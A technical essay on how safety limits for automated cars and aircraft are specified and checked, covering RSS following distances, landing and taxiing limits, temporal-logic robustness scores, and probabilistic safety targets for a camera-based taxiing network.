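Doubling the speed doubles the time-gap distance and multiplies the RSS distance by almost 2.7, because its braking terms grow with the square of the speed. If the front car is stationary, the RSS distance at 28 m/s rises to 141.5 m, while the time-gap distance stays at 47.6 m. The time gap is reasonable for steady following behind a car that brakes gently. In the model that Chou and colleagues use, the front car never brakes harder than 0.97 m/s². The time-gap formula doesn't show that assumption, whereas the RSS formula includes its assumptions explicitly.

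The obvious objection to RSS is that the safe distance depends on those assumed values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than b_max, the proof no longer holds and there might be an accident, and that the rear car cannot know what brakes the front car has. The distance also changes a good deal with the values chosen. At 28 m/s, reducing the response time from 1 s to 0.5 s cuts the distance from 92.5 m to 70 m, while reducing b_min from 4 to 3 m/s² raises it from 92.5 m to 130 m. Making b_max infinite would remove the doubt about the front car's brakes, but every car would have to treat the one in front as stationary and keep 141.5 m away, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would not allow a normal flow of traffic.

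They reply that regulators should set the values, because the values determine what a driver may reasonably assume about others. The values could differ for robotic and human drivers, and for wet or icy roads. A follow-up paper, *Vision Zero* (2019), compares this approach to a good human driver, who is "a little bit paranoid" but ignores completely unreasonable events. Leaving the values to regulators is a fair answer to the question of who decides, and it gives a court or an engineer something definite to check, but it doesn't guarantee that drivers will stay within those values. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses theorem-proving software to prove that cars that follow the RSS rules along a lane don't collide, but this proof also covers only cars that keep to the assumptions. However, a front car that brakes harder than b_max causes a crash only if the rear car also responds slowly and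 brakes not much harder than its minimum.

RSS also makes the limit depend on which car is going the wrong way. When two cars approach each other in one lane, both must brake, and the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. The car travelling in the correct direction may brake more gently than the other. With the values above, and braking of 3 m/s² for the car travelling in the correct direction, two cars at 14 m/s need 105 m between them, three times the distance needed when one follows the other.

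An alternative is to compute the limit with software. Chou and colleagues calculate a controlled invariant set, which contains the states from which some controller can keep meeting the requirement forever, whatever the front car does within stated bounds. No controller can guarantee the requirement from a state outside the set, even if the gap is still wide. They start test runs at the edge of this set, where staying safe is hard but possible. In one series, the front car braked as hard as the model allowed, and the failure rate of one of the simpler controllers depended on which limit was used. It broke the 1.7 s time gap in 20% of these runs, came closer than 4 m in all of them, and crashed in 13%.

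### Limits for one phase of a landing

Some limits make sense only during part of an operation. Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023), in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, formalize the final approach of a small aircraft that lands by camera. They take their limits from FAA material and pilots' experience:

| Quantity | Permitted range | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
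| Forward speed | 1.3 times stall speed, minus 5 to plus 10 knots | Type of aircraft |
| Sideways speed | Up to 3 knots either way | Nothing |
| Descent rate | Zero to twice the rate of a 3° descent | Forward speed |
| Sideways offset | Within a 2° angle of the runway's axis | Distance to the runway |
| Height | Roughly between a 2.3° and a 3.7° descent path | Distance to the runway |

All five apply until the aircraft is 15 feet above the ground. There the flare begins, in which the pilot raises the nose to soften the touchdown. The aircraft is supposed to lose speed at that point, so a speed limit that continued to apply would count every normal landing as a violation. (How a formula expresses "until" is a matter for the next section.)

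The limit on sideways offset narrows as the aircraft gets closer:

|y| ≤ (x + d_r)·tan 2°

where y is the offset, x the distance to the start of the runway and d_r the distance from there to its far end, which is where the two sides of the angle meet. That is a sensible shape, but with the published value of d_r, 3,048 m, the aircraft may be 134 m off the axis when it is 800 m out, and still 106 m off at the start of the runway. An aircraft that far to the side would be about to land on the grass. The value is the length of a runway for large jets, and a smaller d_r helps only in part: with 1,000 m, the limit at the start of the runway is still 35 m. In the simulations the limits on offset, height and forward speed were rarely broken, and Shoouri and colleagues call them loose enough for the approach. Most of the violations concerned sideways speed and descent rate.

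Shoouri and colleagues also checked the limits against real flights, which few teams do. An airliner approaching New York and a Cessna over Ann Arbor both broke the limit on forward speed, and the airliner was outside the height limit at the very end. The team suggests noisy sensors as a cause, and adds that the limits are rough estimates that pilots don't have to follow exactly. Wind could also be a cause, because the formulas treat ground speed and airspeed as the same, which is only true in still air. A moderate headwind could use up the 5-knot allowance. If ordinary landings by human pilots violate a limit, a violation by the automatic system is weak evidence of danger.

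### A simulated driver as the limit

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on a motorway. Its benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver", a phrase that contains no quantity to limit. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) quotes a related requirement from the UN proposal, that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To make this testable, engineers run a scenario with a simulated human driver. If that driver avoids the collision, it counts as preventable, and the automated system must avoid it too. The limit therefore comes from a simulation and changes with the details of the scenario.

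The result depends on which driver one simulates. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) uses four:

- The Reg157 model comes from a paragraph of the regulation on cars that cut in. It reacts when the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) falls below a threshold, and brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 s.
- The careful and competent driver of the regulation's Appendix 3 first lifts the foot from the accelerator, which slows the car by 0.4 m/s², and then builds up to braking at 7.59 m/s².
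- A driver who follows RSS keeps the distances derived above.
- The fuzzy safety model works with degrees of danger. Between a distance that is clearly safe and one that is clearly unsafe, it brakes gently, and harder as the gap gets smaller.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that, under the regulation, the fuzzy model uses a reaction time of 0.75 s, comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 6 m/s². The model accounts for a neighbouring car only if that car is ahead and moving sideways toward the ego vehicle's path.

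A worked case shows how far such drivers can disagree. A car cuts in 15 m ahead and travels 10 m/s slower. The Reg157 driver needs 10 × 0.35 = 3.5 m for the reaction and 10²/(2 × 6) = 8.3 m for the braking, 11.8 m in all. The collision is preventable, so an automated system that crashes here fails. Now take a driver with the fuzzy model's reaction time and maximum braking, who also needs about half a second to build up the full braking force. This driver needs 18.1 m and crashes, so the same crash by the automated system would be excused. Both drivers brake at 6 m/s², and the difference comes from the reaction time and the build-up. For gaps between about 12 and 18 m, the choice of driver decides the verdict. (The full fuzzy model can start braking while the other car is still moving across, which would narrow the disagreement.)

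*Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) applied these models to cut-ins and found that the careful and competent driver often brakes early, even when the speed difference is small, whereas RSS hardly brakes when the speeds are similar. The comparison is about comfort and smoothness as much as collisions, so it is stronger evidence that the models behave differently than that they would pass and fail different systems. Evaluators can also introduce differences when they adapt a model. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) reduces the fuzzy model to a yes-or-no check of whether the situation is safe, which discards the gradual response that distinguishes the model.

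*A Quantitative Method* estimates the probability that a skilled, attentive driver could not avoid the collision, so "preventable" becomes a matter of degree. It leaves the question of whether the simulated driver resembles a real one to future work. The assumed braking values in RSS have the same weakness, but it is harder to see here because a driver model has more parameters and a reader can't follow their effect in a single formula.

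The newest UN rules still compare automated driving with human driving, but no longer for only one function. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. Such a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted the same text under two treaties. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries in the 1958 agreement recognize each other's approvals, while the 1998 agreement, through which the United States, Canada and China take part, has no mutual recognition. WAM reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the secretary of the UN working party behind them told AFP that he expected January 2027. The later date is probably safer to use because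 it comes from a named official.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft prescribes no single performance metric. Manufacturers must instead submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. A manufacturer that wants to claim its system matches a competent driver will therefore have to choose a driver model, or some other function, and defend its parameters.

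## Requirements that hold over time

An aircraft starts 4 m from the centerline and steers back toward it. Its |cte|, sampled once per second, is 4.0, 2.5, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4 m. With Boeing's limit of 1.5 m, f is +2.5, +1.0, −0.3, −0.7, −0.4 and −0.1, so the aircraft is over the limit at the first two samples and within it at the other four. The requirement "stay within 1.5 m of the centerline" doesn't settle whether this run is a success, because one sample beyond the limit may or may not count as a failure. If it doesn't, someone has to decide how long a deviation may last and whether an aircraft that has recovered must stay within the limit.

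Engineers write such decisions in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators for time. Fremont and colleagues used metric temporal logic. The closely related signal temporal logic builds its formulas from inequalities on measured quantities, such as |cte| ≤ 1.5. In both, "always" (□) requires a statement to hold at every moment, and "eventually" (◇) requires it to hold at at least one moment. Either operator can have a time bound, so ◇[0,10] means "at some moment in the next 10 seconds".

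### Computing the robustness

The robustness ρ of a formula is a number that is positive when a recorded run satisfies the formula and negative when the run violates it. For a single inequality it is just the margin, here 1.5 − |cte|, which is f with the sign reversed. A few rules, which Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, call the traditional robustness, extend it to longer formulas:

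| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| not A | robustness of A with the sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two |
| A or B | the larger of the two |
| always A | minimum of A over the time interval |
| eventually A | maximum of A over the time interval |

"Always" takes the minimum because one bad moment is enough to break it, and "eventually" takes the maximum because one good moment is enough to satisfy it. (A robustness of exactly zero is inconclusive, as *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) notes.)

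For the run above, the robustness of "always within 1.5 m" is the margin of the worst sample, −2.5. The formula for "within 10 seconds, reach 1.5 m and stay there" is ◇[0,10] □ (|cte| ≤ 1.5). The inner operator, □, is evaluated first and gives, for each second, the worst margin from then to the end of the run.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (m) | −2.5 | −1.0 | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
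| Worst margin from here on (m) | −2.5 | −1.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

"Eventually" then takes the maximum of the bottom row, which is +0.1. The same run fails one interpretation of the requirement by 2.5 m and passes the other by 0.1 m.

The values in the bottom row never decrease from left to right, because a later start leaves fewer samples that could be bad. The maximum is therefore at the latest start the formula allows, and "within 10 seconds, reach 1.5 m and stay there" is equivalent to "from second 10 on, always within 1.5 m". Nothing before second 10 affects the result, so an aircraft could run off the pavement at second 4, return to the line by second 10 and pass. In a recording shorter than 10 seconds, such as this one, only the last sample affects the result.

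An engineer can close the first gap by adding the harm limit as a second requirement. On the runway with edges at 10 m, and leaving the width of the aircraft aside, that gives

□ (|cte| ≤ 10) and ◇[0,10] □ (|cte| ≤ 1.5)

The first part has a robustness of 10 − 4.0 = 6.0, the second still has 0.1, and "and" takes the smaller, 0.1.

### Short deviations, recovery and "until"

The formula □ ◇[0,2] (|cte| ≤ 1.5) allows short deviations throughout a run by requiring the aircraft to be within the limit at least once in every stretch of 2 seconds. The recording contains four such stretches, with best margins of 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, so the robustness is +0.3. But an aircraft can satisfy this formula indefinitely while exceeding the limit for 1.9 seconds at a time and only touching it in between.

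*An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) rules this out with a formula that requires the system to recover from a violation within a time α and then stay recovered for a time β. The result is a pair of numbers, in units of time, that measure how early the recovery came and how much longer than β it lasted. With α = 3 s and β = 2 s, the example run gets (1, 1), because the aircraft is back within the limit one second early and stays there for three recorded seconds. A follow-up, *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), ranks (1, 1) above (−1, 2), because −1 means the system recovered one time unit too late. The pair doesn't measure distance, so an aircraft that strayed to 1.6 m and one that strayed to 16 m get the same numbers if they came back at the same time.

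A formula can also require a quantity to settle without fixing the value it settles at. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) scores such a property, bounded stabilization, by finding the 8-unit stretch of time where the signal varies least. For taxiing, this would be a poor substitute for a limit on cte, because an aircraft that taxis steadily along a line more than 5 m from the centerline, as many of Sharifi and colleagues' did, would score very well.

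The landing requirement of Shoouri and colleagues, whose five limits stop applying at the flare, needs one more operator:

(Φ₁ and Φ₂ and Φ₃ and Φ₄ and Φ₅) until (height ≤ 15 ft)

To compute the robustness of "A until B", take each moment in turn and find the smaller of two numbers, the margin of B at that moment and the worst margin of A up to then. The robustness is the largest result over all moments. "Until" also requires B to happen at some point. An aircraft that breaks off its approach and climbs away therefore violates the requirement, although breaking off can be the safest thing to do. (The limit on descent rate, which forbids climbing, would fail it anyway.)

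All of these numbers depend on how often someone samples the run. Mehdipour and colleagues show a signal that exceeds its threshold so briefly that sampling it fewer than 15 times a second misses it. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s with a heading error of 30° moves 2.5 m sideways in one second, which is more than the 1.5 m limit. A tester should therefore sample the true position from the simulator much more often than the network receives an image.

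### Four thousand runs of one network

Fremont and colleagues first wrote Boeing's requirement with "always". To vary the tests more, they also let the aircraft start up to 8 m to either side of the centerline. If starting positions are spread evenly over that range, about four runs in five begin more than 1.5 m from the centerline and fail "always" at time zero, whatever the network does. The team therefore weakened the requirement, giving the aircraft 10 seconds to get within 1.5 m of the centerline and requiring it to stay there afterward. Each simulation lasted 30 seconds, so the weaker requirement applies to the last 20.

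The testers at Berkeley varied six conditions: the distance along the runway (up to 2,000 m), the sideways offset, the heading (up to 30° off), the time of day (6 am to 6 pm), the type of cloud and the amount of rain. They chose the ranges so that an aircraft could always reach the centerline within 10 seconds. Boeing had supplied the network without describing its training images, so that the testers would not know in advance what gaps those images had. The published figures come from a second round, for which the Berkeley team trained its own copy of the network with Boeing's settings. Only a little more than half of the over 4,000 randomly sampled runs satisfied the formula.

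To find the causes, the team plotted robustness against each condition. The aircraft consistently failed in the early morning, which Fremont and colleagues attributed to dim light, and almost always passed in the late morning. Under dark stratus clouds, it did much worse than under a clear sky at 8 am but better at 2 pm. Brightness couldn't explain the poor results on clear afternoons, since the network did very well at noon. When the team compared the camera images, they noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon.

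They tested this idea by fixing the aircraft's position, removing the clouds and varying only the time of day, first with shadows and then with shadows turned off in the simulator. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off. The evidence for the other two causes, dim light and the crossing runway that hides the markings about 1,450 m along, is weaker because they inferred those causes from the plots, the images and the airport map.

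Three retrained networks, each trained on as many images as the original, did better:

| Training images | Satisfied the formula | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of all the conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| More evenly spread sample | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. Errors at the crossing were harder to fix. Even the last network typically strayed several metres there, though it rarely left the runway. It did worse than the other two retrained networks along the rest of the runway. Adding images to an existing training set had even less predictable effects. When the team enlarged the set by 20% with general images, 85% of runs satisfied the formula, but when they added the same number of images of the crossing, only 73% did.

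The team also used the test results to guide a search, using a sampler that shifts toward conditions in which earlier runs failed. The sampler took around 1,200 runs of the first retrained network to concentrate on the crossing. By then it was drawing about 79% of its starting points from between 1,400 and 1,600 m, which is a tenth of the range.

These results, published in 2020, come from one prototype network in one simulator and are weak evidence of how a newer network would behave. Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. The percentages are shares of deliberately varied test runs, not failure rates in service.

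### What one worst moment hides

Suppose a second aircraft starts 4 m from the centerline and stays there. Under "always within 1.5 m" its robustness is −2.5, the same as for the aircraft that recovered in two seconds. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on a road. Two paths around a broken-down vehicle leave the lane by the same distance, so their standard robustness is the same, even though on one of them the car never returns to the lane. Mehdipour and colleagues call this "locality", because a single moment determines the robustness. They call the corresponding effect between the parts of a formula "masking".

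This also makes robustness a weaker guide for a search. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, changed the steering and speed response of a simulated car and looked for the smallest change that would make it break its limits. Two different changes gave worst-case robustness values of 0.130 and 0.125, a difference too small to give a search program much guidance. The team added a second guide, the similarity between the car's worst paths before and after the change, which was 0.900 for the first change and 0.995 for the second. With both guides, the search found smaller harmful changes than with robustness alone in four of six test systems, but only larger ones in the other two.

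Another remedy is to average over time. When an "always" requirement is violated, Mehdipour and colleagues average the margins over the whole interval, counting any that aren't negative as zero. (They first scale all quantities to between −1 and 1, but metres are easier to follow here.) The aircraft that recovers now gets (−2.5 − 1.0)/6 ≈ −0.58, while the one that stays 4 m out gets −2.5. In a test on a simulated car, the engine had to stay below 4,000 rpm and the speed below 100 for 30 seconds. A search with the standard robustness found a run that broke both limits, but the speed violation had no effect on the score because the engine violation was larger. A search with the averaged score found a more severe failure, though it needed 56 evaluations instead of 35 to find its first failure.

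Averaging can score a brief, severe violation as milder than a long, slight one, which for a safety requirement is a more serious drawback than computing time. In one 30-second run, the aircraft is off the runway, 12 m from the centerline, for one second and on the centerline otherwise. In another, it taxies 2 m from the centerline for all 30 seconds. The averages are −10.5/30 = −0.35 and −0.5, so the run that left the runway scores better. The standard robustness values are −10.5 and −0.5, which rank the runs in the order most people would want.

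Averaging across requirements can also understate a violation. In an example from Halder and colleagues, a run violates one requirement by 100 and barely satisfies another, with +0.1, and an averaging measure gives −50. Their own measure still combines statements using the minimum and maximum. It changes only the score of each single inequality, adding a term for how long a violation lasts to the term for its size. A weight sets the relative importance of the two terms. Halder and colleagues call the tuning straightforward, and numerically it may be, but choosing the weight is a judgement about safety because it determines whether a long, shallow deviation counts as worse than a short, deep one.

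Some averaged measures can't handle the formulas needed for taxiing. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) introduced averaged versions of the operators to express, among other things, how promptly something happens, which an ordinary "eventually within 10 seconds" doesn't measure. However, *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) describes a measure combining space and time that doesn't support one temporal operator inside another, as in "within 10 seconds, reach 1.5 m and stay there."

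Smoothing addresses a different difficulty. Many optimization programs work out from the slope of a function which way to go, and the minimum and maximum have sharp corners where the slope jumps. A common smooth replacement for the maximum of n margins x₁ to xₙ is

(1/k) · ln(e^(k·x₁) + … + e^(k·xₙ))

where a larger k brings the result closer to the true maximum. It always comes out too high, by up to ln(n)/k. Take an aircraft that is 1.6 m from the line at each of four samples, so that it never gets within 1.5 m and the true robustness of "eventually" is −0.1. With k = 1 the formula gives +1.29, with k = 10 it gives +0.04, and only with k = 20 or so does the sign come out right, at −0.03. A failing run can therefore get a passing score. The technical term for what has gone missing is soundness, the guarantee that the sign of the score matches the verdict. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning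 STL Tasks* (2020) observes that most of the metrics then new gave it up for computational gains. The averaged score of Mehdipour and colleagues keeps it.

None of these measures has displaced the original. In October 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring* still describes the minimum and maximum version as the most common in testing and monitoring. For a safety verdict this seems right to me-

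 at least where a single bad moment can do the harm. The other scores are more useful for steering a search or for ranking runs that have already failed.

### Metres against degrees

"And" takes the smaller of two margins, even if one is in metres and the other in degrees. Under the taxiway limits of 8 m and 35°, an aircraft 6 m from the centerline with a heading error of 28° has margins of 2 m and 7°, so the robustness is 2 and comes from the position. If the programmer works in radians, the heading margin is 0.12, and the robustness comes from the heading. The choice of units doesn't change the sign, and so doesn't change the verdict, but it would change the direction in which a search program tries to push the aircraft.

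In the landing requirement, for example, the limit on sideways speed is 1.5 m/s, so its margin is never more than 1.5. The limit on sideways offset is more than 100 m throughout the approach, so the offset can affect the combined number only when the aircraft is within 1.5 m of that limit.

The usual way to compare margins in different units is to divide each by a typical size. Dividing by the limits gives 2/8 = 0.25 for the position of the taxiing aircraft and 7/35 = 0.20 for its heading, whatever the units. This assumes that using 80% of the permitted heading is worse than using 75% of the permitted distance, which nobody has shown. Dividing by the range of each quantity, as the averaged score of Mehdipour and colleagues requires, means choosing the ranges beforehand. The heading has the smaller scaled margin with ranges of 10 m and 180°, but the position does if the 10 m range is changed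 to 100 m.

*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) avoids combining the margins. Its example is a car whose speed must be above 20 whenever its engine is above 4,000 rpm. If this requirement is written with "or", its robustness at each moment is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. The first can be in the thousands and the second only in the tens, so the speed rarely affects the result. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would make the imbalance 60 times worse. Most industrial requirements have this form, in which a trigger calls for a countermeasure.

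In each round, their search program uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm to pick one half of the formula, then tries to lower that half's robustness alone. It favours the half on which it has been making more progress, measured against that half's own earlier values. With this method, changing the units made almost no difference to the results. The method covers only formulas of the form "always (A and B)" or "always (A or B)", and it produces a failing run. An engineer who needs one number for how close a passing run came to failure, combining metres and degrees, still has to choose a scale.

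## How often the limit may be broken

Robustness describes one recorded run, but a fleet in service makes thousands. Although the network always gives the same estimate for the same image, the images vary because an aircraft at the same spot meets different light, shadows and weather each time. The network will be badly wrong on some of these images, and nobody can list those in advance. If "shall not leave the runway" means "never, in any run", no finite amount of testing can confirm that the requirement is met, and a large enough fleet will probably break it.

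The usual way out is to keep the function f and limit how often it may reach zero:

P(f reaches zero at some moment of a taxi operation) ≤ 10⁻⁶

Civil aviation calls such a number a target level of safety, meaning the highest acceptable probability of a harmful event per unit of operation. The value here, one runway excursion per million taxi operations, is Denney and Pai's example. They do not explain how an authority arrives at it. The f in this formula must be the one for the pavement edge, because even a good system will exceed a tracking limit of 1.5 or 2 m far more often than once in a million runs.

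### Per second, per run or per hour

"99.9% safe" means little until someone adds a unit. Suppose an aircraft is within its limit with a probability of 99.9% at each second, and a taxi run lasts three minutes. If the seconds were independent of one another, the probability of getting through the whole run would be

0.999¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.84

so about one run in six would break the limit. If the 99.9% applied to each image instead, and the camera took ten images per second, the result would be 0.999¹⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.17, and five runs in six would break it.

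The seconds aren't independent, because an aircraft that is 6 m from the line will still be about 6 m from it a second later. An aircraft that spends 0.1% of its time over the limit is over it for an average of 0.18 seconds per run. If each violation lasts 20 seconds, about one run in 110 contains a violation. If each violation lasts the whole run, only one run in 1,000 does. The per-second figure alone therefore shows only that between 82% and 99.9% of runs are free of violations. The lower end assumes that every violation lasts one second and no run has more than one.

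A limit stated per hour is also ambiguous, because the hours may cover only taxiing or the whole flight. Denney and Pai convert a million taxi operations into 10⁶ × t flight hours, where t is the average length of a taxi operation. With t = 0.05 hours (three minutes), the target becomes one excursion in 50,000 hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour of taxiing. Someone else might count the whole flight. A two-hour flight with a taxi run at each end has a permitted excursion probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, which is 20 times lower for the same aircraft. An hourly rate also makes slow taxiing look safer, since an aircraft that takes twice as long over each run, with the same number of excursions, has half the rate. For a hazard that arises on each trip along the runway, the taxi operation is probably the better unit.

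### From a target to something an operator can count

Nobody can observe a probability directly, so Denney and Pai turn the target into a safety indicator, which consists of a metric, a threshold and an exposure. The metric is a count over many runs, unlike f, which describes one moment. For the taxiing aircraft, the metric is the number of lateral runway excursions in service, the threshold is 1 and the exposure is a million taxi operations. The fleet meets the indicator if it has at most one excursion in that many operations.

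Chance has a large effect on such a small count. A fleet whose actual rate is exactly 10⁻⁶ meets the target, but it will still miss the threshold in about 26% of such periods by having two or more excursions. A fleet with three times that rate will still pass about 20% of the time.

An indicator can also apply to one operating context, meaning one set of conditions. Denney and Pai use the example of taxiing at 25 knots in low visibility at dusk, on a wet runway with no crosswind. They reduce the exposure from 10⁶ to 10⁵ operations if 10% of taxi operations take place in these conditions, so the indicator allows one excursion in 100,000 such operations.

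One excursion in 100,000 over a tenth of the traffic adds 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶ to the overall rate. That is the whole target, so nothing is left for the other 90% of operations. If an operator divided the traffic into ten equally common contexts and gave each the same indicator, a fleet could have ten excursions in a million operations and pass all ten checks. Denney and Pai say that the target must first be divided among the contexts, but they don't do this in their example. With equal shares, each context would be allowed one excursion per million of its own operations, and the fleet would need ten million operations to check them all.

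### Loosened limits and no accidents

The same kind of indicator works for the protections that keep a mistake from becoming an excursion. One such protection, perception failover, disengages the neural network when its estimates can no longer be trusted. In a worked example with invented numbers, Denney and Pai start from 32 flight tests before deployment, in which the failover worked 24 times, or 75%. From this they derive an indicator of at most two failures in ten taxi operations.

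The example then measures practical drift, the gradual loosening of limits described earlier. Once the aircraft is in service, the operator lets the network steer for longer before the failover is triggered. Over the next ten operations, the failover violates its original requirement four times. Adding these ten operations to the earlier tests gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%, and the estimated probability of an excursion rises from 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. Denney and Pai call the ratio of the two probabilities the risk ratio, which here is 1.49. The official risk level doesn't change, because it comes from a table with only five grades of probability.

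The operator then also allows a larger cross-track error and delays emergency braking to match. Now the estimate is 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, fifteen times the original value and over the target, and still no aircraft has left the runway. That is what one would expect. At this rate, a fleet has a 79% chance of completing 1,000 taxi operations without an excursion, compared with 98% at the original rate, so a clean record of that length hardly distinguishes the two. (The original value is itself above 10⁻⁶. In this example Denney and Pai simply assume that the risk level they start from meets the target.)

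This only works if the operator keeps counting failures against the original requirement. If the operator had redefined a failed disengagement to match the looser practice, some or all of the four failures would have disappeared from the record, along with the warning. Denney and Pai insist on this, and they suggest also using the trend in the risk ratio over time as an indicator.

The ratio of 1.49 reflects a higher estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured, as well as the operator's decision. Denney and Pai infer from the four failures that something had obscured the markings on four occasions, and they raise the estimated probability of obscured markings from 5% to 6.7%, an increase of a third. The failover's probability of failure rises from 25% to 28.6%, only about a seventh. If the risk along this path is roughly the product of the two, most of the increase in the first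 step comes from the obscured markings rather than the loosened limit. Denney and Pai distinguish changes in the environment from changes in how people operate the system, so an engineer using the ratio would want to compute the two contributions separately.

### The probability of being within 2 m now

Asaadi and colleagues calculate the probability that the aircraft's actual cte is below the pilots' 2 m limit at a single moment, given what the system can observe on board. They use a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities and repeated at each time step. (It is not a neural network.) The unknown variable is the actual cte, divided into nine intervals. The observed variables are the camera image, the neural network's estimates of cte and heading error, and a yes-or-no signal that indicates whether the image looks unlike the training data.

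The actual cte at each step depends on the actual cte one step earlier, because the aircraft has inertia, and on the two earlier estimates, because the controller used them to steer. The current image provides further evidence, which 280 decision trees, trained on images with known positions, convert into a probability for each of the nine intervals. The probability that the aircraft is within the limit is the sum of the probabilities for the seven intervals between −2 m and 2 m.

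Asaadi and colleagues built the model from about 37,000 flight simulator images, taken at constant taxiing speed under clear and overcast skies between 7:30 am and 2 pm. The model also looks ahead six steps of 0.33 seconds each, or about two seconds in total. They chose this horizon based on how long an aircraft would take to run off the side of the runway after passing 2 m. In the scenario they plot, the probability of being within 2 m is about 95%.

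This 95% is a degree of confidence about one moment. It doesn't mean that the aircraft is over the limit 5% of the time, and it can't be compared with a target of 10⁻⁶ per taxi operation. It is meant to support a decision, which requires a separate threshold. Asaadi and colleagues treat the requirement as no longer assured when the probability of being beyond 2 m reaches 30%. They chose this value with their industrial partner's engineers to balance the risk of running off the runway against stopping too often. The threshold tolerates a 29% chance of being beyond 2 m, but 2 m is only the tracking limit, and an aircraft that exceeds it can still be on the runway.

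The validation compared the model with the simpler method of relying on the neural network's own estimate of cte. The table shows how many violations of the 2 m limit each method detected, and how often each raised a false alarm while the aircraft was within the limit. The first network was trained on afternoon images and the second on images taken in clear weather.

| Network and test conditions | Violations recognized: own estimate | Violations recognized: Bayesian model | False alarms: own estimate | False alarms: Bayesian model |
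|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, clear, 7:30 am | 95% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| First, clear, 10:15 am | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| First, overcast, 7:30 am | 85% | 100% | 13% | 0% |
| Second, clear, 11:45 am | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2% |
| Second, overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% | 99% | 0% | 20% |

In the last row, the second network's estimate put the aircraft within 2 m of the line in 99% of the cases in which it was actually further out. The Bayesian model caught nearly all of these cases, but it also raised a false alarm in one out of five safe situations. Asaadi and colleagues are "cautiously optimistic" about the model, which seems about right. All the images came from one simulator, and a perfect score on a finite set of images does not rule out an error rate well above 10⁻⁶.

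### Replacing the network with its error rates

Calculating the probability that the limit is broken during a whole run requires following the closed loop through all the ways it can go wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera and the 24-layer neural network with a table of how often the network confuses one position with another, so they don't have to analyze either one.

They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and sorted the results into the coarse steps of cte and heading described earlier. In 7,035 of the images, the aircraft was pointing roughly straight ahead. The network classified 4,748 of these correctly, 2,139 as pointing to one side and 148 as pointing to the other. In the model, an aircraft pointing straight therefore gets a correct heading estimate with probability 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675, and the two wrong estimates with probabilities 0.304 and 0.021.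 Engineers call a table of actual against estimated classes a confusion matrix. The size of the model depends on the number of classes, not the number of parameters in the network, so the method works for networks far too large for proof software.

Simple models of the controller and the aircraft's movement complete the loop. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Păsăreanu and colleagues write their two requirements, the taxiway limit of 8 m and the heading limit of 35°, as questions about this chain:

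P=? [ F (|cte| > 8) ]

P=? [ F (|he| > 35°) ]

F means "eventually", like the operator ◇ in the previous section, and P=? means that the probability is to be computed. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, computes it from the probabilities of all possible paths, so there is no sampling error at this stage.

The entries in the table come from a sample, so they have sampling errors. The 0.675, estimated from 7,035 images, is accurate to about ±0.011 with 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues use a tool called FACT to carry these uncertainties through the chain and give the final probability a confidence interval. This matters most where the table has zeros. Of 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing to one particular side, the network classified 91 as straight and none as pointing to the other side. A model that uses the raw frequencies gives this last error a probability of zero, but its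 actual rate could be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. Steering on an estimate with the wrong sign can turn the aircraft further toward the edge.

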